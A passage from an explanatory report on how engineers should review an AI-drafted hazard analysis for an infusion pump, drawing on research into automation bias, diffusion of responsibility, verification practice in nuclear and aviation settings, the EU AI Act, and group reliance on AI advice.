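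For the pump, the company could have an engineer and the AI analyse the same old designs separately, and count the known faults that both miss. That count matters more than the AI's own score, and with it the company doesn't need to guess a level of dependence for the nuclear formulas. The test needs many known faults, because even if none of 30 were missed by both, the true rate at which both miss a fault could be as high as about 10%.

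The company should repeat the test after each update, because an update can raise the AI's overall score without making it a better second reviewer. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of a screening AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figure stayed at about 45%.

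During these tests, the AI reviewer should work from the design documents and test logs, without seeing the first AI's draft or the engineer's comments. It should work the same way once it is in use, or the test results will not apply. The company also needs to record how many of the AI reviewer's correct findings the engineers accept at the review meeting. If they reject nearly all of them, the AI is not doing a second reviewer's job, however accurate it is.

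If the AI fails these tests, the company might still consider using it as MASAI did, to decide which items need two human reviewers. That would be riskier for a hazard analysis than for mammograms, because every woman screened has a scan for the AI to score, but a hazard missing from the draft has no row to score. An AI that scored the pump draft row by row could send the air-in-line alarm to a second engineer, but it couldn't flag key bounce, which the draft omits.

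## How unclear roles spread responsibility

Suppose the company releases the pump, a key bounces so that one press registers twice, and a patient receives ten times the intended dose. An AI tool had written the hazard analysis, and two engineers had signed it. An investigator who asks which engineer was responsible could be asking whether either felt that finding key bounce was their job, whether either deserves blame, or whether either could have stopped the release.

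The person who feels responsible for a safety analysis may not be the one who has authority over it or takes the blame for it. An engineer may feel responsible for the whole analysis but have no authority to delay the release. A manager may take the blame for a draft they never opened. Someone with the power to reject the draft may never have thought it was their job to look for missing causes. How responsible engineers feel during the review affects how hard they look. The prospect of blame, or the power to say no, can strengthen that feeling but doesn't guarantee it.

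Blame also depends on what evidence the engineer ignored. The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak and strong forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article argues that the weak form is plausibly negligent. An engineer who accepted the row on air in the line without opening the test log would fit that description. The key bounce case is less clear, because nothing in the project folder contradicted the draft. The case for negligence would be stronger if the folder had contained a file of past pump failures that nobody read.

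### From bystanders to social loafing

Research on shared responsibility grew out of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched without helping. The newspaper later acknowledged that it had exaggerated, but the experiment prompted by its report doesn't rely on the report being accurate. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students sit alone in separate rooms and talk over an intercom about their personal problems. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. The students could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

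| People the student believed could hear the seizure | Students who sought help before the voice cut off | Average time to seek help | Chance that at least one person in such a group would have sought help by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The student and one other | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The student and four others | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column comes from Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is one person's chance of helping and n is the number of listeners. It assumes that listeners act independently, which is reasonable when they cannot communicate. By the time the voice cut off, five bystanders would have been no more likely than one to have summoned help, because each was much less likely to act than a lone bystander. The group would also have been slower to help. Within 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have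 helped about half the time, while a group of five would not have helped at all.

Darley and Latané suggested that people hold back because they share the duty to act with others, expect to share any blame, and can tell themselves that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. The students who never left their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students said that the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, although the results show otherwise.

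After his work on emergencies, Latané studied effort on ordinary tasks. In a 1979 study with Williams and Harkins, people asked to shout and clap as loudly as they could made less noise when they believed others were doing it with them. In 1993, Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of this effect, called social loafing, and found a moderate loss of effort across many kinds of task. People loafed more under the conditions already noted for two-person reviews, including when their own contribution was hidden, their work duplicated someone else's or their colleague was capable. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory groups that lasted about an hour, so engineers who have worked together for years may behave differently.

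Social loafing and the bystander effect apply to different mistakes in the pump draft. Social loafing makes people search less hard, so they are less likely to notice that the draft omits key bounce. The bystander effect makes people less likely to report a problem they have already noticed. For example, an engineer may remember hearing that the alarm stayed silent in a test, see that the draft relies on that alarm, and leave a colleague to raise the problem.

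### How the pump review invites loafing

In a document review, the engineers type comments into a shared file, somebody accepts the changes, and the final version has both engineers' names on the cover. Nobody can tell afterwards who questioned the row on wrong doses. Keeping the comments with their authors' names would help, since people in the Berlin experiments checked more when they expected individual feedback. But if an engineer left no comments on the keypad rows, the file still wouldn't show whether they had checked the rows and found nothing or skipped them.

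If the company asks both engineers to "review the draft", they duplicate work. Splitting the rows between them removes the duplication but can create a gap. For example, either the keypad circuit or the pump's software can filter out a double press caused by key bounce. If one engineer reviews the hardware and the other reviews the software, each may assume the other is checking key bounce, and it could go unchecked even though both reviewed their own rows carefully.

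A capable partner can be an experienced colleague, as may have been the case for the early-career nurses in the medication trial, or a machine. An AI tool with a good record may lead both engineers to become less careful at the same time. The original bystander experiment gives slight evidence against the idea that people do less beside a capable partner. Five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in a hospital emergency ward, and all five sought help, in an average of 60 seconds. This evidence is limited because the group was so small and because a seizure is harder to ignore than a row in a table.

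### When people hand responsibility to the machine

Students in Skitka's simulator who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from 0.43 to 0.81 for commission errors.

Their answers may partly have reflected trust in the aid. Students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors, and the link was almost as strong (correlations of 0.44 and 0.59). Someone who expects the aid to be right has less reason to watch the gauges, whether or not they think watching them is the aid's job.

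Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 and −0.44). Skitka writes the opposite, that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But the minus signs imply that those students made the most errors, which also fits better with the results on trust.

These correlations can't show that making people responsible would reduce their errors, but experiments that vary what people are accountable for can test this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either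 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes only when they were not accountable for their performance.

Accountability can also make reviews less careful. If the company holds its engineers to a release date, they have a reason to skip the test log, because opening it delays the review. Telling them that they are "responsible for the review" doesn't make clear whether they are responsible for its accuracy or for finishing it on time.

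### When checking isn't worth the effort

People may accept a machine's answer because checking costs them more than it gains them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working it out takes effort λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), it pays to accept the AI's answer whenever

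P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose an engineer would be right 80% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time. If a right answer earns the engineer 2 points, a wrong answer loses 3, and working without the AI takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point, the engineer does better by accepting the AI's answer whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time. An engineer who understands the odds perfectly will therefore still over-rely on the AI, even though it is less accurate.

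A second reviewer could make this worse through the shared blame that Darley and Latané described. Holstein and colleagues did not model a second reviewer, but if two engineers expect to split the blame, each faces a penalty of 1.5 instead of 3. The threshold then falls to about 51%, so each would accept answers from an even less accurate AI.

Under the model, another remedy is to pay a bonus to people who work out the correct answer themselves. A bonus of λ / P(H), or 1.25 in the example, exactly offsets the effort on average. Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 blurred images. For each image, they could accept an AI's label or choose one themselves. A third of them earned 6 pence per correct answer. The others earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a bonus if they had solved the image themselves. For one group the bonus was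 3 pence on any image, and for the other it was 6 pence, but only on images where the AI was unsure.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
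| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the share of AI labels that people accepted outright, but people often chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's label anyway. Some had no doubt reached the same answer independently. Others wrote that they had agreed with the AI and chose to solve the image for the bonus.

This also complicates what the researchers call under-reliance. On images where the AI tends to be more accurate than people, the bonus on every image cut outright acceptance of the AI's answer from 73% to 30%, but accuracy rose from 81% to 84%. Accuracy should have fallen if people had been rejecting good advice, so many of them probably submitted the AI's answer as their own.

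The gains in accuracy are uncertain. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the weighted test seems to treat the sample as much larger than it was. The gain of about seven points on images where people tend to beat the AI is more promising, but it could also be due to chance for the same reasons. People with that bonus also worked more slowly, getting about 15 images right in the five minutes, compared with about 16 for people without a bonus.

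A company that rewards engineers for the number of comments they make should expect the same behaviour. An engineer can reword a row and record it as a finding without opening the test log. Rewarding extra work only where the AI reports uncertainty is better, provided it does so where the draft is likely to be wrong. The pump draft shows high confidence about the alarm and omits key bounce, so this scheme would not reward extra work on either.

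### Who could have prevented the outcome

Even with the right incentives, the company has to decide who can stop a release. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines responsibility by this kind of power alone. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the procedure, they had a way to prevent it no matter what anyone else did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more people are responsible for the same outcome.

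The main example is the American veto. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

Now suppose that the pump engineers vote in turn, and the draft passes only if both approve:

| First engineer | Second engineer | Result | Who could have prevented it, whatever the other did |
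|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Approved | Both |
| Approves | Rejects | Rejected | The second engineer |
| Rejects | Does not vote | Rejected | Neither |

The top row matters most. If a draft with a fatal omission passes, each engineer can truthfully say that the other could have stopped it. In the last row, the first engineer rejected the draft, but approving it would not have guaranteed a different result, because the second engineer could still have rejected it.

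Naumov and Tao prove that, with two people, the only procedures that never diffuse responsibility are those in which one person can bring about any of the possible decisions, whatever the other does. They call this person a dictator. With more than two people, the others may influence who gets this power, but however events unfold, one person must end up free to choose among all the options. For example, an engineer might send the draft to either the head of hardware or the head of software, and that person's decision is then final.

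The last person with a real choice is responsible for whatever they choose. Anyone who could have ruled out that result earlier is responsible too. So to keep responsibility with one person, the earlier steps can settle only who decides, and must leave every option open. With two people, this becomes a contest over who gets the final choice. Game theory shows that one of them can always win such a contest, so that person effectively has the power to decide from the start.

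Giving one person the final say is necessary to keep responsibility from spreading, but it is not enough. In the American system, Congress has the final say because it can kill any bill and override any veto, but it still shares responsibility with the president when it lets a veto stand. Likewise, if an engineer can block the pump draft and the chief engineer can overrule the block, both are responsible for a block that the chief engineer leaves in place. If a dangerous draft passes, however, only the chief engineer is responsible, because the other engineer could not have ensured its rejection by objecting.

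### Why a second check can still help

The theorem concerns power rather than information. Suppose one engineer checks the draft and writes comments, and another reads them and makes the decision alone. Only the one who decides is responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense, so there is no diffusion, and the company could add more advisers without creating any. The comments can still be valuable. In the earlier example with high dependence, a second check raised the catch rate from 70% to 80.5%. If the person who decides accepts only half of the valid comments, the rate is still about 75%.

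The definition is also narrow. Under it, an adviser who never opens the test log is not responsible for a silent alarm, because the other engineer could have approved the draft regardless of the advice. Most investigators would reasonably blame the adviser anyway.

Diffusion of responsibility may sometimes be worth accepting. If both engineers must approve, either can stop a dangerous draft, whereas an engineer who decides alone can dismiss a correct warning, as the screening panels did with many of the AI's correct flags. The company has to weigh this protection against the chance that each engineer relies on the other to object.

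Secret voting does not solve the problem. The theorem covers only procedures in which people act in turn and see what happened before, and Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, the ballot avoids diffusion because no single voter can guarantee a different result, so nobody is responsible. When two engineers must both approve a draft, responsibility is still diffused even if neither sees the other's vote, because either could have blocked the draft.

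### Taking more responsibility beside an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people blamed the human more than the machine when an AI-assisted decision went wrong. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which partner had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale.

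Participants gave the employee about 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI. This happened whether they imagined themselves or somebody else in the job, and whether the harm was serious or trivial. In one experiment, people who imagined working with an AI took 59 points for themselves, while those who imagined working with a colleague took 48. This seems to be mainly because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the experiment that tested this explanation, perceived freedom to act accounted for about 44% of the effect.

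This is good evidence that people don't always use an AI as an excuse, but weaker evidence about how carefully they check its work. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about imaginary mistakes that an audit had already found, and they acknowledge that they measured what people said, not what people would do. An engineer could skim a draft and still accept most of the blame after an accident. The scale also divided responsibility only between the AI and the employee, so participants could not assign any to the manager who bought the tool or the company that made it.

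The experiments also don't cover two people and an AI, as at the pump company. Daryanto's student programmers felt more responsible when they shared an assistant with a partner, but engineers who review separately might react differently. Each could agree that a machine can't be responsible and conclude that the other engineer must be.

If people readily hold the human responsible, a company may also blame an engineer for an AI's omission after giving that engineer two hours to read the draft and no authority to delay the release. This would be unfair because the engineer had no power to prevent the outcome.

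### Signs of unclear roles in a real review

People who make less effort may not notice it, so factual questions should work better than asking engineers how responsible they feel, especially if a manager puts the questions to each engineer separately before the review closes. Records of the review can also help, although most of the signs have an innocent explanation too:

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
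|---|---|---|
| Asked who checked for double key presses, each engineer names the other | The check belongs to nobody | They agreed on a split and one of them misremembers it |
| Both approved the row on air in the line, but neither opened the test log | Each relied on the other or on the draft | They already knew the test results |
| The second signature on a long draft follows minutes after the first | The second engineer relied on the first | The second engineer had finished reading and was waiting |
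| A comment reads "someone should look at this" and has no reply | Someone noticed a problem and left it to others | They settled it in conversation |
| The engineers disagree about who can stop the release | Nobody knows who has the power | The company recently changed the rule |

The manager could also ask what would go unchecked if one of the engineers were on holiday. If nobody can name anything, the two may be duplicating each other's work, or one of them may be signing off without checking anything. If the answer is "the keypad", the manager can ask that engineer what they did to check it.

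## Assigning each check to a named person

The pump company can avoid much of this confusion by writing down, before the review starts, who makes each check. Industries with dangerous equipment have done this for decades. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) advises contractors that run nuclear sites and other hazardous facilities. American airlines must follow the federal rules in *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* (eCFR). *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how two airline pilots check each other.

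| Check | Who makes it | What the checker may see | What the checker confirms | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification at a nuclear site | A second person, trained on that system | The procedure and the equipment, but not the first person at work | The equipment matches the procedure | Industry experience, without figures |
| Concurrent verification at a nuclear site | A second person, trained on that system | The first person's action, once each has identified the component alone | The action is the right one and goes as planned | Industry experience, without figures |
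| Required inspection of an aircraft | An authorised inspector who did not do the work | No limit in the rules | The item passes or fails; a record identifies whoever approved the work | None in the rules |
| Cross-check in the cockpit | The pilot who is not flying | The other pilot's intention, before the action | The action is right, usually aloud and without a signature | Accidents and research on captains |

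### Checking a valve at a nuclear site

A person who watches a colleague read the procedure, find a valve and turn it will naturally assume it was the right one. The Department of Energy therefore wants the checker to come later and alone, read the procedure and test the valve by hand.

Some tasks can't be checked separately afterwards. Closing a half-open valve to count the turns again would undo the original setting, and a finished cover doesn't show the order in which its bolts were tightened. For these tasks, both people are present during the work, but each first works out separately which component the procedure means. The torque inspector in Swain and Guttmann's handbook skipped this kind of separate step by asking the assembler for the number.

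A checker who finds a mismatch must stop and tell the responsible supervisor rather than correct it, because the mistake may be the checker's own. In a document review, the same rule would prevent a second engineer from quietly rewriting a row that the first engineer got right.

The Department's closest parallel to an AI draft is a calculation that operators need before they start a reactor, which predicts the control rod position at which the chain reaction will sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in the calculation until the startup was under way, and operators had to shut the reactor down. The Department then told all its reactor sites to do the calculation twice, independently. If a computer does the arithmetic, two people must work out the inputs separately, and a manager must settle any difference before startup. By this standard, running an AI tool twice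 on the same project folder does not produce two independent analyses of the pump, because if the folder lacks the keypad's circuit diagram, both runs lack it too.

The Department mainly argues that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. That is true, but the operators are rarely independent. The randomised trial with nurses is better evidence because it measured how many more errors a second check caught.

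The Department does not want a second check on everything, either. A site can exempt a component if setting it wrongly would not affect the system, or if an operator would notice the error at once. An indicator light alone is not enough, because such lights have failed for long periods without anyone noticing. The pump draft relies on an alarm in much the same way as such an exemption would rely on a light.

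### Keeping the inspector separate from the work

Under the eCFR rules, airlines must identify the maintenance work that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and nobody may perform the required inspection of their own work. The rules include no data to support this ban, but it fits Whaley and Kelly's explanation of dependence. A mechanic who misread the manual while fitting a part will probably misread it again while inspecting the part.

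Who "did the work" is less obvious when an AI tool wrote the draft. An engineer who wrote the instructions for the tool, asked for changes and edited the result has shaped what the draft covers, so the company should treat that engineer as the author and give the checks to other people.

Airlines must also keep a list naming each inspector and the inspections they may perform, and tell each inspector in writing what their responsibilities and limits are. Only the inspectors' own supervisors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule an inspector's decision, so a manager in charge of maintenance alone cannot do so to get an aircraft back by morning. This rule might be the most useful one for the pump company to copy, because an engineer who finds a silent alarm a week before the release date will need the same protection.

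Another rule covers twin-engine aircraft on routes far from an airport. Airlines should avoid working on two similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, either a different technician must work on each system or a second qualified person must supervise, and somebody must then test the result. This makes it less likely that one person's mistake disables both systems. An AI tool could likewise repeat one mistake in its rows on two safeguards. If the pump had two sensors for air in the line, a different engineer could check the row for each sensor.

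### What the second pilot does

One pilot flies and the other monitors. Before changing an autopilot setting, for example, the pilot flying says what they intend to do and the pilot monitoring confirms that it is right. Both then watch whether the aircraft does what they expect. The pilot flying can also ask a question, such as "Is the next turn to the right?"

The pilot monitoring knows the expected answer before checking it, as does a nurse who hears the dose from a colleague. In flight, there may be no time for a blinded check, and the crew can often see quickly whether an action has worked. In a hazard analysis, there is time for a blinded check, and the team can't quickly see whether a judgment was right. The pump engineers could still use the routine for late changes, with one engineer announcing an edit and another confirming it before it enters the file.

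The division of work can change during a flight, but one person remains in charge throughout. If a fault keeps the captain busy with a checklist, the captain may ask the first officer to fly and also talk to air traffic control, which is normally the pilot monitoring's job.

Airlines began to train crews in teamwork after accidents in which the aircraft was sound enough to land. One crew ran out of fuel, and another was distracted by a faulty landing-gear light. Shively and colleagues also cite a study that linked a captain's leadership and communication to the crew's performance. This evidence supports teamwork training in general, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the spoken check.

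### How the US Army and Navy used similar weapons

Organisations can give the people who operate similar machines very different roles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify and fire at a target without human input, although a person can halt the attack.

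The Army made automatic firing the default for its Patriot missile system and trained operators largely through rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units had three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Some of the incidents happened in a mode that required a person to approve the attack, and the operator approved it. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board also blamed the system's displays, software and operating procedures, so the operators' role was only one cause.

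The Navy gave people more to do with AEGIS. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

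A few accidents in two different conflicts cannot show which approach is safer, especially without a count of the correct decisions. But they show that people can fail by approving a machine's mistake or by disregarding its correct answer. An engineer whose only job is to approve rows is in a similar position to the Patriot operators. Telling that engineer to distrust the draft could lead them to reject correct rows. It would be better to ask them for the evidence behind each row, which they need whether the draft is right or wrong.

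### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes duties for people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Its *Article 14* requires the companies that supply these systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

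Awareness alone is weak protection, since the students in Skitka's study knew the aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. The duty to assign competent people with authority and support probably matters more, although the Act sets no minimum time for their work.

Under the Act, an organisation may not act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database, unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. "Separately" suggests that each person must make their own comparison, although both start from the AI's match. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first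 one's answer.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed the general starting date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for organisations that use the systems. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

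The pump company's drafting tool probably falls outside these rules because it helps engineers write a document, whereas the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product. AI inside the pump that stopped the flow when it detected air would be much more likely to be covered, and the 2028 date would then apply. The Commission may still limit the Article 14 duties where medical device law already provides equal protection. The company can use Article 26 as a checklist anyway, because an engineer needs competence, authority and time to do the job whether or not the law requires them.

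### Where to spend human effort on an AI draft

Before dividing the work, the company needs a rough idea of how often AI drafts are wrong. Siddique cites several published results. Diemert and Weber (2023) found that 64% of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that an expert needed to correct about half the unsafe commands listed by ChatGPT-4. Qi and colleagues (2025) tested four models on HAZOP, a method in which a team works through ways a process could depart from its design, such as "no flow" or "too much flow". They found that 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

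These rates measure different things, and today's tools are probably better. Suppose the pump draft has 60 rows. Checking a row against the evidence takes 10 minutes, correcting a wrong one takes another 20, and writing a row from scratch takes 25. If half the rows are wrong, using the draft takes an average of 20 minutes per row, 5 fewer than writing from scratch. At the error rates that Qi and colleagues found, it takes 23 to 26 minutes, which saves little or no time. The two methods take equally long when 75% of the rows are wrong. An engineer could therefore check 20 random rows first and return the draft if 15 or more are wrong.

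With a much better tool, only three of the 60 rows might be wrong. A random sample of 20 rows would include one of them on average, so sampling can show whether a draft is worth correcting but can't replace checking every row that could involve a death.

The AI's risk ratings deserve particular suspicion. Collier and colleagues (2025) found that language models were adequate at thinking of hazards but struggled with risk assessments that depend on numbers. *SAFARI* found a similar weakness in tests on cars. The engineers should therefore rate each hazard's severity and likelihood themselves before they see the AI's ratings.

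These rates don't measure how many hazards the AI left out, so the company can use them to budget time for checking the rows but not for searching for missing ones. That search is easy to neglect. Siddique estimates that people who review AI output spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking what is there, because this work has a clear end and shows visible progress. The figure wasn't measured, but the reasoning is plausible. An engineer who has an afternoon to check 60 rows will probably finish them and have no time left for anything else. The search for missing hazards therefore needs separate time and, ideally, a different person.

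### Four duties for the pump review

The company could divide the review among three checkers and a decision owner, the one named person who accepts or rejects the final analysis and is accountable for it. The hours below are guesses for a 60-row draft.

| Duty | Competence | Time | Information | Authority to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards before reading the draft | Understands how this kind of pump works | 4 hours | Design documents and test logs, but not the draft | Can keep the draft locked until the list is finished |
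| Trace each claim in the draft to evidence | Can read test logs and standards, and rerun a test | 10 hours | The draft and all the evidence, but not the other checkers' comments | Can mark a row as unsupported, which blocks approval |
| Search only for what is missing | Has seen pumps fail in hospitals | 4 hours | Reports of past failures, then the draft, but not the first checker's list | Can add a hazard or cause, which blocks approval until someone deals with it |
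| Sign (the decision owner) | Can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | 2 hours | All the results, with the checkers' names | Can reject the draft and delay the release |

The engineer who traces claims has to write down which document supports each one. For the row on air in the line, the engineer has to open the test log, which records the two silent runs. If the log is unclear, the engineer can rerun the alarm test. The Department of Energy accepts some tests as independent verification because they prove the result by a different method from the one used to set up the equipment.

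This duty doesn't help much with key bounce. Users do press wrong keys, so the engineer would find evidence for that row and move on. The person who lists hazards first may think of key bounce. The person who searches for missing hazards has a better chance, because they start from reports of real failures and look for each one in the draft. The FDA's published examples include this fault, so the searcher would check for it even if nobody remembered it. The search won't find a hazard that no pump has ever had, so the company depends on the first person's list for those.

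The reviewers should also have different expertise. Siddique distinguishes knowledge of the technology, knowledge of standards, experience of real failures, understanding of where people will use the product, and judgment about risk. In one example, a certified safety engineer is strong on standards and judgment, a field expert knows the technology and its setting, and a test engineer has seen how things fail. Siddique thinks AI is most useful for work on standards. Even so, the engineer who traces claims should open every standard the draft cites, because Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools cite standards that do not exist.

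A checker can block approval, but the decision owner can lift the block by giving a written reason. Without this power, one stubborn checker could stop the project. The power also makes the decision owner the only person responsible, in Naumov and Tao's sense, if a dangerous draft passes. The owner should not be answerable for the release date, and nobody who is answerable for it should be able to overrule the owner. Airlines protect their inspectors in a similar way.

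No experiment described here has tested this set of duties, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts. For example, each checker produces a separate result under their own name, and people in the Berlin experiments worked harder when they expected individual feedback.

### A version for two people

The four duties take 20 hours in total, the same as two engineers who each spend 10 hours reviewing everything, so a small company worried about sparing four people would not need more staff time. Siddique estimates that the two engineers would spend 12 to 14 hours checking the rows and 6 to 8 hours searching for missing hazards. The four duties allow 10 hours for tracing claims and 8 for the search, including 4 before the checker has seen the draft.

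The disadvantage is that only one person traces each row. Where a wrong row could lead to a death, a second person should repeat the work without seeing the first result. This adds less than two hours for ten such rows.

Two people can share the duties as follows:

1. The first engineer lists hazards while the draft is locked. Meanwhile, the second reads reports of past failures.
2. The first engineer opens the draft and traces its claims. The second searches it for missing hazards and causes.
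3. The first engineer traces the second's additions. The second repeats the trace for the most dangerous rows before seeing the first's results.
4. The second engineer reads everything, then signs or rejects the analysis.

Someone else also checks each engineer's work. The AI tool should run from fixed instructions so that neither engineer becomes the author of the draft by steering it. The second engineer is less independent than a separate decision owner would be, because they may be reluctant to reject an analysis they helped improve. If the company has a qualified manager who can spare two hours, that manager should sign instead.

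If 20 hours is still too much, the company can follow the nuclear sites and skip rows where a mistake would do little harm or be obvious at once. Skipping half the rows saves five hours. The company should cut the hours for listing and searching last, despite the time pressure that Siddique expects from managers.

### Closing the gaps between duties

Narrow duties can also leave gaps, because each person may check only what they were assigned. The most dangerous gaps come from dividing the product, as when hardware and software reviewers each leave key bounce to the other. The four duties instead divide the work by type of check, so each person who looks for hazards covers the whole pump, from the key press to the drug entering the patient.

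The two engineers could still each leave a missing cause for the other to check. The row on wrong doses lists one real cause but omits another, key bounce. The engineer who traces claims could regard key bounce as a missing hazard, while the engineer who searches for missing hazards could see that the draft already covers wrong doses. The written duties need to assign missing causes to the engineer who searches for omissions, even when the hazard itself is in the draft.

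Changes to the draft create another gap. If someone corrects the air-in-line row after it has been traced, the new wording has no evidence behind it until someone traces it again. The eCFR rules require airlines to have procedures for reinspecting work after an inspector finds a fault, and for making sure mechanics finish inspections interrupted by a shift change before the aircraft returns to service. The pump company needs the same arrangement for when an engineer falls ill or moves to another project. The decision owner should give the unfinished duty to another named person and tell the rest of the team.

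In the pump review, the decision owner should be responsible for any check that nobody has accepted, just as airlines remain responsible for their aircraft when they hire another company to do the maintenance. The owner has only two hours for the whole job and can't make the check personally, so they must either find someone who can or delay the release.

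## Discussing the draft and settling disagreements

The checkers' results will conflict in places. One engineer may reject a row that another accepts, or add a cause that the others find far-fetched. The decision owner could settle these conflicts from the written comments, but a meeting lets people explain their evidence and correct each other. There is also a risk that the group will defer too early to a confident colleague or to the wording of the AI draft. Two experiments have compared groups and individuals who received the same AI advice, and their results differ on whether groups or individuals follow mistaken advice more often.

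### Groups that followed the AI more

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Group members discussed each case in a chat window and had to agree on an answer before moving on. Everyone first practised on cases with feedback, so they had seen the program make mistakes.

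| Result | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the program when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the program more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out because the program was right in only 57% of the cases, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be chance. If the program were right 80% of the time and people relied on it just as much, groups would be about 7 percentage points more accurate than individuals. The extra harm would cancel out that advantage if accepting a wrong answer did about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is quite possible for an infusion pump.

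The program may have gained its influence through the way groups used it in discussion. In the chat logs, many groups opened by saying whether they agreed with it, and some members cited it to support their own view. When members could not persuade each other, some groups settled the matter by following the program. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Chiang and colleagues did not test how much of the difference such tie-breaking explains.

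A rough calculation suggests that pairs going with the program when they disagree could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. It assumes that each group member is as likely to follow the program as a person working alone, that members form their opinions independently, and that groups of three go with the majority. A group of three would then follow a wrong prediction 54% of the time, compared with 53% for one person. A pair would follow it unless both members rejected it, which gives 1 − 0.47², or 78%. For the 49 groups of three and 43 pairs in the experiment, the average is 65%, close to the observed 68%. By the same calculation, groups would reject 23% of correct predictions, and they rejected 24%.

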